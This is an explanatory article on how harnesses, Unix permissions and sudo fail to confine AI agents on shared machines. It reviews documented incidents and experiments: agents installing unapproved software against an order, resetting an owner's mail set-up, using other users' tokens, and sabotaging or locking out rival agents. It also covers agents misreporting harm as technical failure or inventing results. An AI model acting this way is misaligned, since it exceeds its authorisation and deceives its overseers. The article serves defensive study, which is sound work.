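# Sandboxing AI agents' filesystem access on shared machines

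## How agents share accounts, files and tools on one machine

An AI agent is a language model that a program called a harness runs in a loop. The harness gives the model tools, which are functions for actions such as running commands and editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw all work this way. They often run directly on somebody's laptop or server, where other agents and other people also keep files. Sandboxing means limiting a process from outside it, so that the limits hold whatever the process tries to do. For files, a sandbox determines which directories an agent can read or write. Agents need these limits because one that lacks a tool for its task may look for one elsewhere on the machine, change something that belongs to another agent, or install software that nobody approved. Whether the machine allows this depends mostly on the user account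 the agent runs under.

### From the model's output to an open file

A language model only produces text. To read a file, it emits a structured request (a tool call) that names one of the harness's tools and supplies the arguments. For a shell tool, the argument is a command line such as `cat /srv/plans/draft.txt`. The harness parses the request and may check the command against its own rules or ask a person to approve it. Then it starts a process to run the command. When that process tries to open the file, the kernel, the core of the operating system, either opens it or returns an error. The harness feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next request. A single session can repeat this loop hundreds of times, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026).

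Every process has a numeric user ID, which represents an account, and one or more group IDs. A new process normally inherits these from the process that started it, so the agent's commands run under the same account as the harness. To decide whether a process may access a file, the kernel compares the process's IDs with those on the file. It has no access to the prompt, the model's reasons, or any line in an instruction file telling the agent to leave other directories alone. Two agents running under one account have the same user ID, so ordinary file permissions cannot distinguish between them.

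A harness's own rules on file access cover less than a user might expect. Most harnesses give the model built-in tools for reading and editing files, and a shell tool for everything else. A harness can vet every call to a built-in tool because it carries out the call itself. As Zhong and colleagues point out, it does not carry out the operations within a shell command, so its rules on built-in tools do not cover those operations. OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools* warns that if an operator switches off the file-writing tools but leaves the shell on, the agent can still write wherever the filesystem allows. Anthropic describes a similar limit in Claude Code. In manual permission mode, the harness asks the user before its file tools go outside the starting folder, but a shell command that the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can.

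The kernel uses the working directory only as the starting point for relative paths, so it doesn't confine an agent either. A path that begins with a slash starts from the root of the filesystem instead, and `..` leads to the parent directory. OpenClaw's *Multi-agent routing* describes an agent's workspace, the directory where it should work, as the "default cwd, not a hard sandbox" (cwd means current working directory).

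*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with operating systems. An operating system's kernel enforces its boundaries from outside the user's process, whatever the user does. In many OpenClaw-type agents, the model, tools, memory and file access all share one trust domain, and some of the security policy is just text that the model reads.

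### Ownership and permission bits

Linux and other Unix systems record an owner, a group and nine permission bits for each file. The bits set read, write and execute permission separately for the owner, the group and everyone else. People write them as three digits, often with a zero in front, and get each digit by adding 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute.

If a file has mode 0640 and belongs to the account `ann` and the group `staff`, a process under `ann` can read and write it, because the 6 is 4 (read) plus 2 (write). The 4 lets members of `staff` read the file. If `ben` is in that group, his processes can read it but get "Permission denied" when they try to write. The final 0 gives everyone else no access, so a process under `carl`, who is not in `staff`, cannot read or write the file.

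According to the Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel uses only one of a file's three permission digits. It uses the owner's digit if the process's user ID matches the file's, the group's digit if only a group ID matches, and the last digit otherwise.

Directories use the same bits a little differently. Execute becomes "search", which is permission to pass through the directory on the way to something inside it. The kernel checks this at every directory along a path. A directory with mode 0700 therefore shuts other accounts out of everything beneath it, including files whose own modes would let anyone read them. Write permission on a directory, together with search, covers creating, renaming and deleting what it contains. This has a consequence that surprises people: a process can usually delete or replace a file that it has no permission to write, provided it can write to the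 directory. (Temporary directories such as `/tmp` normally carry an extra bit that prevents this between accounts.)

The standard advice for secrets is to store them in files with mode 0600, which lets only the owner read and write them. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* recommends this mode for the main configuration file and 0700 for the directory that contains it. Anthropic's Claude Code stores its login credentials in a file with mode 0600 on Linux and in the system's encrypted Keychain on macOS.

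Mode 0600 protects a file well from other accounts, but not from another agent in the same account. That agent's process runs under the owner's user ID, so the kernel applies the owner's permissions, which allow reading and writing. Making the file read-only (0400) barely helps, because a file's owner can change its mode back.

Administrator rights remove even the protection between accounts. The administrator account on Unix is root, with user ID 0. On Linux, according to *path_resolution(7)*, root's power over files comes from two capabilities. One overrides all permission checks, except that it does not allow running a file with none of its execute bits set. The other gives read access to every file and search access to every directory. The `sudo` program lets an ordinary account run a command as root if the machine's configuration allows it. Pirch and colleagues describe its purpose as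 raising a user's privileges temporarily for a specific task. But an agent with unrestricted `sudo` can run every command as root, so it can read and change a colleague's files even if their mode is 0600.

### What an agent consists of on disk

Much of what determines an agent's behaviour is in ordinary files that its account can edit. A University of Maryland lecture on Claude Code sorts these files into those that cover what the agent should know, what it may do, and what it can use.

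The harness adds the text of instruction files to the model's input. In Claude Code, the main instruction file is `CLAUDE.md`. OpenClaw uses several, including `AGENTS.md` for operating instructions and `SOUL.md` for the agent's persona. Pirch and colleagues stress that such files guide the model but don't enforce anything, so later text in the same session can override them.

An agent's settings files hold permission rules, which govern what it may do, and hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically when a set event occurs. Anthropic says Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits, including those to permissions and hooks, to sessions already in progress. So anyone who can write to an agent's settings file can often change its permissions and hooks while it is working.

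An agent can use two main kinds of extension, MCP servers and skills. An MCP server is a separate program that offers tools to the agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. A configuration file lists the servers that the agent should connect to. A skill is a folder of instructions for some kind of task. Pirch and colleagues explain that a skill is generally a description and does not run, and that the model chooses at run time which tools to call. But a skill can come with its own tools, and installing such a skill puts third-party programs on the machine.

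An agent also accumulates credentials and transcripts. The stored credentials let it log in to the model provider, messaging services and whatever else it uses. The transcripts record its sessions, so if a tool reads a file of passwords, the passwords end up in the transcript. Claude Code stores its transcripts in plain text, and Anthropic says "OS file permissions are the only protection" for them. OpenClaw similarly tells operators to treat disk access as the trust boundary for its transcripts.

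OpenClaw gives each agent its own workspace, state directory and credential store, and its documentation describes the agents as isolated. By default, though, all of these directories are under `~/.openclaw` in a single account's home directory, and the agents also load skills from a shared folder there. The separation determines which files the harness loads for each agent but doesn't restrict which files a shell command can open.

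### Four arrangements of accounts and machines

**One account for all agents.** When a developer opens two terminal windows and starts an agent in each, both agents run under the developer's account by default. OpenClaw also runs several agents under one account, in a single process called the Gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, a Gateway serves one operator or one team whose members trust each other, and commands on the host run without approval prompts by default. An agent outside a sandbox can by default also read and search the sessions of every other agent on the same Gateway. OpenClaw considers this intended and tells operators whose users do not trust each other to run separate Gateways, ideally under separate accounts or on separate hosts. Agents can also share a login. scitex-agent-container's *Claude Code credential & settings files* describes a small fleet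 of machines on which all the agents of a host use one Claude Code identity and one `~/.claude` directory. The document covers only that project's own set-up, so it does not show how common the practice is.

When each agent has its own account, permission bits can restrict access between them. Agent A can't read or write agent B's file if its mode is 0600, and can't reach anything under B's directories if their mode is 0700. The agents still share whatever the bits leave open, such as programs in system directories and files that anyone may read, along with anything an administrator deliberately opens to both. If two agents work on one project, somebody will probably create a group and a directory that the group can write to, where each agent can alter the other's work. If an agent keeps its configuration file in that directory, having a separate account no longer protects that file from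 the other agent.

**One account for each agent, with `sudo`.** A command run without `sudo` still fails if it strays into another agent's directory, which catches accidents. But an agent that responds to "Permission denied" by repeating the command with `sudo` can read or change any file that root can. Administrators understandably grant `sudo` because installing system packages usually requires it, but it allows far more than that unless they restrict it to particular commands.

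**Separate virtual machines that share a server or a store.** A virtual machine has its own kernel and disk, so `sudo` on one gives no rights over the files on another. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week trial of this arrangement in February 2026, in which researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. Each agent had its own cloud machine with a 20-gigabyte volume, and some had `sudo`. People and agents exchanged messages on shared Discord servers. Agents on separate machines can share only what the common service allows. On a network drive or in a code repository, access depends on the credential each agent presents, so two agents with the same key effectively share an account. Every agent in the trial could also rewrite the files in its own workspace, including its operating instructions, so a message from outside could lead an agent to change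 those files even if the sender had no access to them.

### Two agents and one converter

A hypothetical example shows what sharing one account permits. Two agents run under a server account called `agents`, with no sandbox and no `sudo`. Someone asks agent A to convert `report.docx` to PDF. A can edit text and run shell commands, but it has no document converter. Agent B, which a different colleague maintains, has one in its own tool directory, and B's configuration file names the converter and sets its options. A's instruction file tells it not to change anything outside its own directory and not to install anything without asking.

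| Path | Owner and group | Mode | Contents | What the kernel permits A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/home/agents/a/work/` | `agents`, `agents` | 0700 | A's workspace, with `report.docx` | List, create, replace, delete |
| `/home/agents/a/tools/` | `agents`, `agents` | 0700 | A's tool directory, without a converter | Add a program and run it |
| `/home/agents/b/tools/` | `agents`, `agents` | 0700 | B's tool directory | List, add, replace, delete |
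| `/home/agents/b/tools/convert` | `agents`, `agents` | 0500 | B's converter | Read, copy, run; also change, once A has reset the mode |
| `/home/agents/b/config.json` | `agents`, `agents` | 0600 | B's configuration file | Read, change |
| `/home/agents/b/credentials.json` | `agents`, `agents` | 0600 | B's stored credentials | Read, change |
| `/usr/local/bin/` | `root`, `root` | 0755 | Programs for every account | List and run only |

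A is firmly refused only in the last row. Its process runs neither as root nor in root's group, so the last digit of the mode applies, and 5 allows reading and executing but not writing. In every other row, A has the owner's rights. B's colleague set the modes with some care, closing B's files to other accounts and making the converter read-only, but this makes no difference to A. If B ran under its own account and owned these same files, the same modes would deny A all access to them.

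A therefore has several options for its PDF, all of which the kernel permits. It can run B's converter in place or copy it. If the converter's options don't suit the task, A can edit B's configuration file, which may change how B behaves the next time somebody gives it work. If the machine has network access, A can also download another converter into its own tool directory. This needs no administrator rights and touches none of B's files, but nobody has approved the installation. Finally, A can stop and report that it has no converter.

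### Ability, authorisation and tendency

The table shows only what A can do. Whether A is authorised to do it depends on what people have permitted. A's instructions forbid editing B's configuration and installing a converter but, as real instructions tend to, they leave gaps. They don't mention running B's converter or reading B's credentials, though it is hard to imagine that anyone meant to let A read the credentials.

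The word "owner" is also ambiguous. Shapira and colleagues use it for the person who sets an agent up, has administrative control over it and can change or revoke its permissions. For the kernel, an owner is an account. In the example, A and B have different owners in the first sense but the same owner in the second, so the kernel lets A edit B's configuration whether or not B's colleague has agreed to it. The kernel would also stop A from installing a converter for everybody in `/usr/local/bin/`, even if A's colleague had told it to.

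A third question is what an agent tends to do, which has to be learned by watching agents at work rather than from file modes or instructions. Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing file access, most of them from GitHub issues, and concluded that agents do this "regularly". The reports are good evidence that misuse happens and of the forms it takes, but not of how often it happens, because nobody files a report about a session in which the agent left other people's files alone. In addition, 83 of the reports describe a weakness with no demonstrated harm. Shapira and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate failure rates. Measuring a rate would require giving A the same task many times and counting the runs in which it touched B's files, and the result would hold for that model, harness and wording of the instructions.

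## Reported cases of agents changing files and installing software without permission

In the example of the two agents and the converter, agent A would go in four steps from an ordinary request to the outcome B's colleague has most reason to fear. First, A lacks a capability its task needs. Second, it searches for a substitute on the machine or on the internet. Third, it alters something that is not its own, such as B's configuration file. Fourth, it installs or enables something new, such as a downloaded program, a skill, an MCP server or a background job that keeps running after the task ends.

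Each reported case includes only some of these steps, which matters when choosing a defence. A rule against reading outside the workspace stops an agent from searching there, and a rule against writing outside it stops the agent from changing files there, but neither stops it from installing software inside the workspace.

### An unapproved installation in a research lab

The best-documented case comes from the Digital Epidemiology Lab at the University of Cincinnati, which ran six agents for its daily work. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs the case from conversation logs, shell history, configuration files and a later forensic review. A primary agent, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations. It ran continuously and received messages from the lab's principal investigator over Telegram. An oversight agent, which used Anthropic's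 Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed work in the lab but ran only when the investigator opened a session with it. Four more agents covered research, writing, data analysis and student mentoring. The agents left each other messages in shared files.

The primary agent could run any shell command without any prior check. Under the guidelines in its `SOUL.md` file, it was supposed to ask before sending emails or public posts, before doing anything that left the machine, and whenever it was uncertain, but also to "be resourceful before asking". Neither instruction was given priority, and no file mentioned installing software. An agent whose output expressed no uncertainty could therefore install a program without plainly breaking the written guidelines.

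Six hours before the incident, the investigator shared a social-media thread about a command-line program for Google Workspace, Google's suite of email, calendar and document services. The primary agent recommended "immediate installation". The oversight agent objected that nobody had looked into the program's security or shown that the lab needed it, and the investigator agreed to postpone the decision. The oversight agent then sent the primary agent a specific order to stand down, which the primary agent acknowledged. The order was only a message, so it didn't restrict what the shell would run.

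Later the investigator forwarded the primary agent a thread about the same program, for discussion. The thread included ready-to-copy installation commands. When the investigator asked for the day's insights, the agent listed some real faults, including a failed morning briefing and a mismatched login token, and presented the program as the solution. The investigator, who mixes Spanish and English, replied "continué", meaning that the agent should go on talking. The agent replied that with the investigator's approval it would proceed to install the program, and it ran the first command in the same turn.

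| Minutes after the thread arrived | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The agent ran an installer for the program's skills | The installer stopped at a question that needed an answer |
| 4 | The agent ran it again with an option that accepts every question | 107 skills installed; the list of installed skills overwritten |
| 6 | The agent started the program's login set-up | Failed, because the system could not find the program |
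| 7 | The agent installed the program globally, outside the project directory | Succeeded |
| 9 | The agent started the login set-up again | Failed, because it needed Google's cloud command-line tools |
| 10 | The agent tried to install those tools with `sudo` | Refused, because the account had no `sudo` rights |
| 12 | The investigator asked what it was installing and told it to stop | The agent stopped |

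The paper's abstract mentions 107 unauthorised components, an overwritten system registry and an attempted administrator command. The components were the 107 skills in one repository, and a single command fetched them all. The registry was `skills-lock.json`, a project file that listed the agent's skills. It had 17 entries for skills the lab had been using, and afterwards it had only 107 new ones. The installer seems to have replaced the contents as a side effect, since the log contains no command in which the agent edited the file itself. The directories of the 17 original skills were still intact, so the lab could rebuild the list. The agent tried the administrator command once, and it failed.

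Cuadros and Maiga stress that after each failure the agent moved on to a more privileged operation without going back to check whether it had permission. The log supports this. But any developer whose installation went wrong would type the same commands to install a missing program and whatever it depends on. The commands were a violation only because the investigator had decided against the program, and a filter that checked them one at a time could not have detected that decision.

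The refusal of `sudo` was the only restriction on the account that worked. The paper lists `sudo` among the agent's tools, but the account did not have permission to use it. The global installation succeeded without `sudo`, so the account must have had write access to the global package directory. Cuadros and Maiga think the agent would probably have gone on to set up credentials for the lab's email, calendar and cloud services, which it could not yet reach. This is a projection, but a reasonable one, because the agent had already attempted the login set-up twice.

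### What the lab's first review missed

About 18 hours later, the primary agent reported the episode to the oversight agent without being asked. It described the episode as a technical failure, saying that a dependency was missing, that installing it required `sudo`, and that the lab needed a secure way to manage such things. It didn't mention that the installation was unauthorised. The oversight agent found the global package in a review and removed it. The lab then added a "zero tolerance" section on system modifications to the primary agent's instructions. Nobody noticed the 107 skill directories or the overwritten list until a forensic review three days after the incident. In the meantime, the agent's platform could have loaded any of the new skills.

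Cuadros and Maiga credit the partial detection to the oversight agent's independence. It used a different model, had not seen the forwarded thread, and did its review the next day. They may be giving independence too much credit, because the investigator had stopped the installation the day before, and the primary agent's message about it has the same 18-hour mark as the review. The published record doesn't show how much the oversight agent would have found unaided.

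The repair is also a little at odds with the paper's own advice. Cuadros and Maiga recommend that the machine enforce refusals, because an agent can always weigh one message against others. But the only new control in their list of repairs is more text in an instruction file. The primary agent acknowledged that text, as it had acknowledged the order to stand down.

### Did the forwarded thread cause it?

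Cuadros and Maiga offer two labels for what happened. "Directive weighting error" means that the agent gave more weight to a general instruction to be resourceful than to a specific order not to install the program. "Ambient persuasion" describes the trigger, which is ordinary material that an agent reads shortly before doing something unauthorised, but that nobody wrote to manipulate an agent. In prompt injection, by contrast, the agent treats text in the material it reads, usually planted by an attacker, as an instruction.

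To explain how a thread about software could have this effect, the paper identifies six features of the thread that research on human influence associates with persuasion. The thread invoked Google's authority, matched the agent's role, promised new abilities, made installation look easy, described other people's enthusiasm and suggested urgency. The researchers chose these features after the incident and concede that most technology announcements share them, which weakens their explanation considerably. The lab had run the agent for about two weeks with the same shell access and found no comparable installation in its logs, but the paper gives no count of how many similar announcements the agent read in that time. If it read dozens, the features explain very little about why it acted on this one.

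The earlier episode also complicates the explanation. Six hours before the incident, the agent had read another thread about the same program and recommended installing it, so the second thread may only have revived an existing preference, as Cuadros and Maiga acknowledge. It is also unclear why the first thread led only to a recommendation. By the second occasion, more faults had occurred that day and the investigator had typed an ambiguous word, either of which could have made the difference. The agent also had an order to stand down by then, but that should have made it less likely to act.

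When questioned afterward, the agent said that the program's benefits were so high that they surely invalidated the earlier order. Cuadros and Maiga rightly decline to treat this answer as showing how the model works. The same model had described the event as a missing dependency when nobody was questioning it, and confessed to bad judgment when the investigator asked about judgment, so neither account is evidence of what produced the commands.

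A simpler explanation is that the lab gave an agent an unrestricted shell, contradictory guidelines and no rule on installation, and the agent took an ambiguous word as approval. Cuadros and Maiga accept that this is partly correct, but reply that it doesn't predict that the agent would turn its summary of the day into an argument for the program, or announce that it was seeking approval while already going ahead. But an agent that had recommended a program in the afternoon might well argue for it again in the evening, with or without a new thread. Cuadros and Maiga also cannot rule out that the model follows conflicting instructions unreliably.

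The lab's practical lesson holds despite this dispute, because a limit enforced by the machine would have worked whatever the cause. The paper discloses a conflict of interest, since the corresponding author built and operated the system and took part in the incident.

### The agent that reset its mail client

Nobody had given the agent in the Cincinnati case a task that required the program. The trial by Shapira and colleagues, in which twenty researchers tested six OpenClaw agents, provides a clearer example of a missing tool. Four agents used the open-weights model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

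Ash, one of the Kimi agents, belonged to Chris Wendler. Natalie Shapira, who was not its owner, asked it to keep secret an invented password that she had sent by email. Ash agreed, but then revealed on Discord that a secret existed. She asked it to delete the email. Ash's mail set-up was incomplete and had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested some partial workarounds. When she kept pressing, Ash looked into other tools and raised the possibility of resetting the whole email account on its machine. Shapira asked for the reset, but Ash explored more alternatives before offering the reset again as a "nuclear" solution. She approved, and approved again when Ash checked with her. Ash then wiped its local mail set-up and reported that the reset was complete.

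Ash claimed to have deleted the secret, but Wendler could still see the email in the mailbox on the provider's website, which the local deletion had not touched. Ash had instead removed its own access to its mail, and Wendler had to reinstall the software by hand. The February version of the paper refers in one place to the agent blowing up its "mail server", while the revised version refers to a mail application. The revised wording is more accurate because the provider's servers were unaffected.

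Unlike the primary agent in Cincinnati, Ash asked for confirmation, but it asked the person who wanted the email deleted. Wendler did not know about the reset or consent to it. Ash lacked a tool, searched for a substitute and chose one that destroyed something its owner needed. The case is not evidence of agents taking other agents' tools, because Ash had its own virtual machine, the mail client was there for Ash to use, and the reset installed nothing.

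The set-up also limits how far the case applies to ordinary deployments. Shapira and colleagues lifted the default restrictions on tools and gave the agents unrestricted shell access. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which says that its agents are not meant for several users and that people the owner doesn't trust should not be able to reach an agent through channels such as Discord. If the researchers had followed this advice, Shapira could not have sent Ash her request. But the advice doesn't address what an agent does with a request that it has no proper tool for, and the trial does not show whether Ash would have done the same for Wendler.

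### Agents that held back, and agents that built things

Another agent in the trial, Jarvis, ran on the same model as Ash and refused a similar request. A researcher who was not its owner claimed that a bank account number in a stored email was wrong and asked Jarvis to correct it by editing the stored data directly. Jarvis may well have been able to do this, because it shared its storage with the program that handled the mail. The researcher argued that this setup must be deliberate, since anyone worried about security would have put the mail program on a separate machine. Jarvis refused repeatedly and said it would handle email only through the intended interface.

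An agent's search for a missing tool can also be harmless. One of the Claude agents, Mira, had no browser on its machine and could not download a research paper because the website blocked its requests as automated traffic. The researchers had prompted another agent, Doug, to teach Mira how to download papers. Doug, whose machine had a browser, explained how it was set up and suggested another address on the same site, which worked. The agents had separate machines, so they exchanged only advice, but on a shared account Mira could have looked for Doug's browser and used it.

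Some agents added scripts, scheduled jobs or skills even though they weren't missing a capability. A researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor whether the file went stale. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. In another test, Ash and an agent called Flux had instructions to respond to each other's messages. Over about an hour, they designed a coordination protocol and wrote a new skill for it that nobody had asked for. Flux also scheduled a job to check for messages from Ash indefinitely, although the agents later ended their relay jobs themselves. These additions were small, but they show that an agent that can write files can install its own extensions without downloading anything.

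Shapira and colleagues report that while they were setting up the machines, agents sometimes got past an obstacle by installing an ordinary software package or writing a small script, though more often they got stuck and needed help. These installations count as authorised because the researchers had chosen separate virtual machines partly so that agents could do this, but the same command might not be authorised on a colleague's server.

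### Reports from users

Cuadros and Maiga had access to logs, as did Shapira and colleagues. Users who report problems with commercial products usually have less evidence, so their reports are weaker. One example is a post on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Its title, *Cursor IDE agent made changes outside of the open directory*, sounds more alarming than the account in the post.

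The user had a folder called `projects` containing separate directories for a front end, a back-end service and a set of shared definitions. Only the front end was open in Cursor. The user asked the agent about an error, and its first fix had no effect. Given a more detailed error message, the agent listed the contents of `projects`, read files in the other two directories without asking, and found the bug in the back end. It proposed changes there, which the user approved in the normal way. The user called the behaviour "very useful" but maintained that the agent should have asked before leaving the open directory.

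The agent did all this with Cursor's own tools for listing, searching and editing files, not with shell commands, so Cursor could have asked first. A reply on the forum treated the report as an important security matter and suggested turning on a sandbox mode. It also said that Cursor blocks direct access by default to some sensitive files, such as those that usually contain passwords and keys, but that the model could still reach them through the terminal. The user could not reproduce the behaviour, and the report covers one session with a version of Cursor from October 2025, so it is weak evidence of how the product behaves today.

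Two of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected come closer to the four steps. In one, an agent installing an MCP server corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, and the user lost the configuration of every server along with the access tokens. In the other, an agent trying to fix a missing header, a file that a compiler needs to build a program, removed the entire toolchain, the set of programs used for building. As Zhong and colleagues describe them, neither case involved a second agent's files.

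Malware can also change an agent's settings file. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in May 2026, malware that had infected about 323 packages in npm, a public collection of JavaScript software, wrote a hook into Claude Code's settings so that it would run again whenever a session started. The malware was ordinary code, with no model making decisions. Finding out whether an agent added an unexplained hook therefore requires the logs.

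### No case of the whole chain

The table sets the main cases against the four steps.

| Case | Lacks a capability | Searches for a substitute | Alters what is not its own | Installs or enables something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary agent in Cincinnati | Only once the installation was under way | No, a message supplied the program | The lab's list of skills, through the installer | 107 skills and one global package |
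| Ash and the mail client | Yes, a way to delete emails | Yes | Its owner's mail set-up | No |
| Mira and the browser | Yes, a working way to download a paper | Yes, with Doug's help | No | Not in the published exchange |
| Ash and Flux's relay | No | No | No | A new skill and scheduled jobs |
| Cursor user's report | Not clearly | Yes, in neighbouring directories | The same user's code, with approval | No |

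None of these agents went from lacking a capability to altering another agent's tool. The Cincinnati case comes closest on the last two steps, but Cuadros and Maiga don't say whether any of the other five agents used the overwritten list. If any did, the installation disrupted their skills too, and the case would be considerably more serious for a shared machine than Cuadros and Maiga present it.

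A limited search also found no published report of the whole chain. The search did not cover news, so this is only weak evidence that such a case has never happened. The best-known trial was very unlikely to produce one because its agents ran on separate machines. The closest it came to interference between agents began when a researcher planted instructions in a document that the agent Ash consulted. Ash then sent another agent, Flux, manipulative emails intended to make Flux shut down.

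In September 2025, Willison (2025) passed on a warning that one agent could edit another's settings to free it from its restrictions. The warning described this as very possible with the tools of the time but did not include an observed case.

### What a single case can establish

One well-documented incident is enough to refute a claim that agents never do something. After the Cincinnati case, a lab cannot assume that an agent that has acknowledged an order will keep following it for the rest of the day. A report with logs can also show which controls failed and which held. In Cincinnati, the message failed to restrain the agent, but its lack of `sudo` rights still limited what it could do. Administrators can use such findings without knowing how common these incidents are.

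These reports don't establish how often agents behave this way. In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, Shapira separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same owner, yet Doug refused and Mira complied. A report about either agent alone would have suggested a firm tendency in one direction. Estimating the frequency would also require the number of failed attempts, which nobody has. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one of them succeeded, and by its own account, the paper doesn't document every unsuccessful attempt.

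Reports can also miss incidents. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account, such as inventing test results, in another 11%. A user who relies on the agent's own summary may therefore never learn of the harm, let alone report it. In Cincinnati, it took three days to find most of what the installation had left behind, even though the investigator had watched it happen. The collected reports thus omit uneventful sessions and an unknown share of harmful ones, and there is no way to tell from them which omission is larger.

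Causes are even harder to determine, because a real deployment has many possible causes present at once. The agent in Cincinnati had a permissive shell, conflicting guidelines, an existing preference for the program, a persuasive thread and an ambiguous reply, all within one day. Cuadros and Maiga say that isolating the thread's contribution would take a controlled experiment that varied what the agent read and kept the rest of the deployment the same.

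## Experiments on agents that meet an obstacle or another agent

Repeated trials can be used to measure how often agents behave in a certain way, which single cases cannot establish. Anthropic has run such trials with agents whose orders conflicted on the same server. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have run them with agents that could not complete a task in the intended way.

### Three agents and one backend

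The experiment with conflicting orders comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The researchers started three instances of one model in Claude Code, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth virtual machine held a Python backend, the server side of an application. Each instance was told to migrate this backend to a different language, such as Rust, TypeScript or Go, and at first did not know about the other two. The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model and watched each episode for four hours.

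The agents had conflicting orders about which language the backend should use, so only one could carry them out. According to Anthropic, all the models soon took the disappearance of their work for deliberate obstruction, though they could have guessed that another agent had different orders. They began to protect their own work and sabotage the others'. Agents disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that kept stopping rival processes, and disguised some of their code as another agent's or as ordinary system software.

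Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes. An episode counted as force if one agent ended the conflict by shutting the others out, as passivity if all but one agent refused to keep taking part, and as a truce if all three agreed on a solution, such as standing down. In the remaining episodes, the agents never settled the conflict.

Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 episodes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unresolved, with dozens in the latter group. Episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours.

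The 98% describes only how the episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout before all three agreed. Anthropic counts these as truces. The four categories therefore don't show how many episodes included a lockout at any point, which would matter to someone whose agent lost its account halfway through a job.

The agents also sometimes reached a truce that a person would not have chosen. In many of the episodes that ended well, they apologised in commit messages or text files, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. But in several Mythos 5 episodes, they held a contest to see which language produced the fastest or otherwise best-performing application. In one of these, the Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust.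 The losing agents gave up the tasks their users had set, though no user had agreed to a contest.

### What administrator rights added

The agents had root access on the fourth machine. In one excerpt, Mythos Preview writes that it could revoke the `sudo` rights of the accounts `u2` and `u3`, so each agent seems to have had its own account with `sudo` rights. Mythos Preview calls revoking them "potentially harmful to real colleagues" but weighs that harm against an endless fight over deployments.

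Ordinary Linux permissions would have ruled out the worst of the sabotage. A process without special privileges can stop only processes running under its own user ID, and changing the system's account records requires root. Agents with separate accounts and no `sudo` could not have stopped each other's processes or disabled each other's accounts. If all three had shared one ordinary account, they could have stopped each other's processes but would have had no separate accounts to disable.

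Taking away root would not have prevented the conflict. Each agent's task required permission to replace the running backend, which also let it replace another agent's version. An administrator could grant this permission narrowly, with write access to one deployment directory and a `sudo` rule for restarting one service. Three agents with these rights could still overwrite each other's work for four hours, but none could lock another out of the machine. Anthropic reports no comparison with narrower rights, so it is unclear how much they would have changed the outcomes. That comparison would have been especially useful because administrators control these rights directly.

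Agents can also disrupt a shared machine without root access or hostility. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they started background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. File permissions don't prevent this, since each agent was only using a service it was supposed to use.

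### Conflicting orders and identical agents

In the experiment with the backend, the researchers deliberately gave the agents conflicting goals. Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real deployment inspired the design, but gives no details. Two teams could give such orders by mistake, but most agents on a shared machine have tasks that can all succeed. The experiment measures what agents do after their orders conflict, but doesn't measure how often that happens. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that as training makes agents more eager to finish their tasks, subtler mistakes may be enough to cause a conflict. The experiment didn't test this prediction, because it didn't vary how sharply the orders differed.

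Agents behaved very differently in another Anthropic test, which gave them a common goal. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but they abandoned most of their changes, which often conflicted. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, the median agent had written most of the code in the files it worked on, so it rarely ran into other agents' changes. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

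Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview largely kept to their own files when building a game, but sabotaged other agents when their orders conflicted. An administrator who had only watched them build the game would have thought these models treat other agents' work much better than they do.

Another limitation is that all three agents in an episode were copies of one model. Anthropic has found that copies often make the same choice. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. This similarity could make a truce easier, because the agents share the same inclination to accept one, but it could also make escalation worse. The 98% applies to Mythos 5 among copies of itself. A single agent from another developer that refused to stop would have prevented a truce, since Anthropic's definition requires all three to agree. The Cincinnati lab ran models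 from two developers, so mixed groups are a practical concern.

### Agents without a login or a tool

Most published measurements involve one agent whose task has become difficult or impossible. Developers report them in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes reports from staff who used the model before its release.

One user asked the model to open a pull request, a proposal to merge code, on GitHub, where the model had no login. Instead of asking the user to log in, the model searched for a credential and found an access token left on an internal system. It used the token even though it was aware that the token belonged to a different user.

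In another case, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a token for the messaging service Slack on the computer it was running on, where Anthropic had intentionally given it broad permissions. It used the token to ask a knowledge-base bot its question in a public channel, from its user's account. This is very close to agent A's search for a converter. The model did not alter anybody's files or install anything, so a rule confining its writes to the workspace would not have stopped it. Stopping it would have required keeping the token out of its reach.

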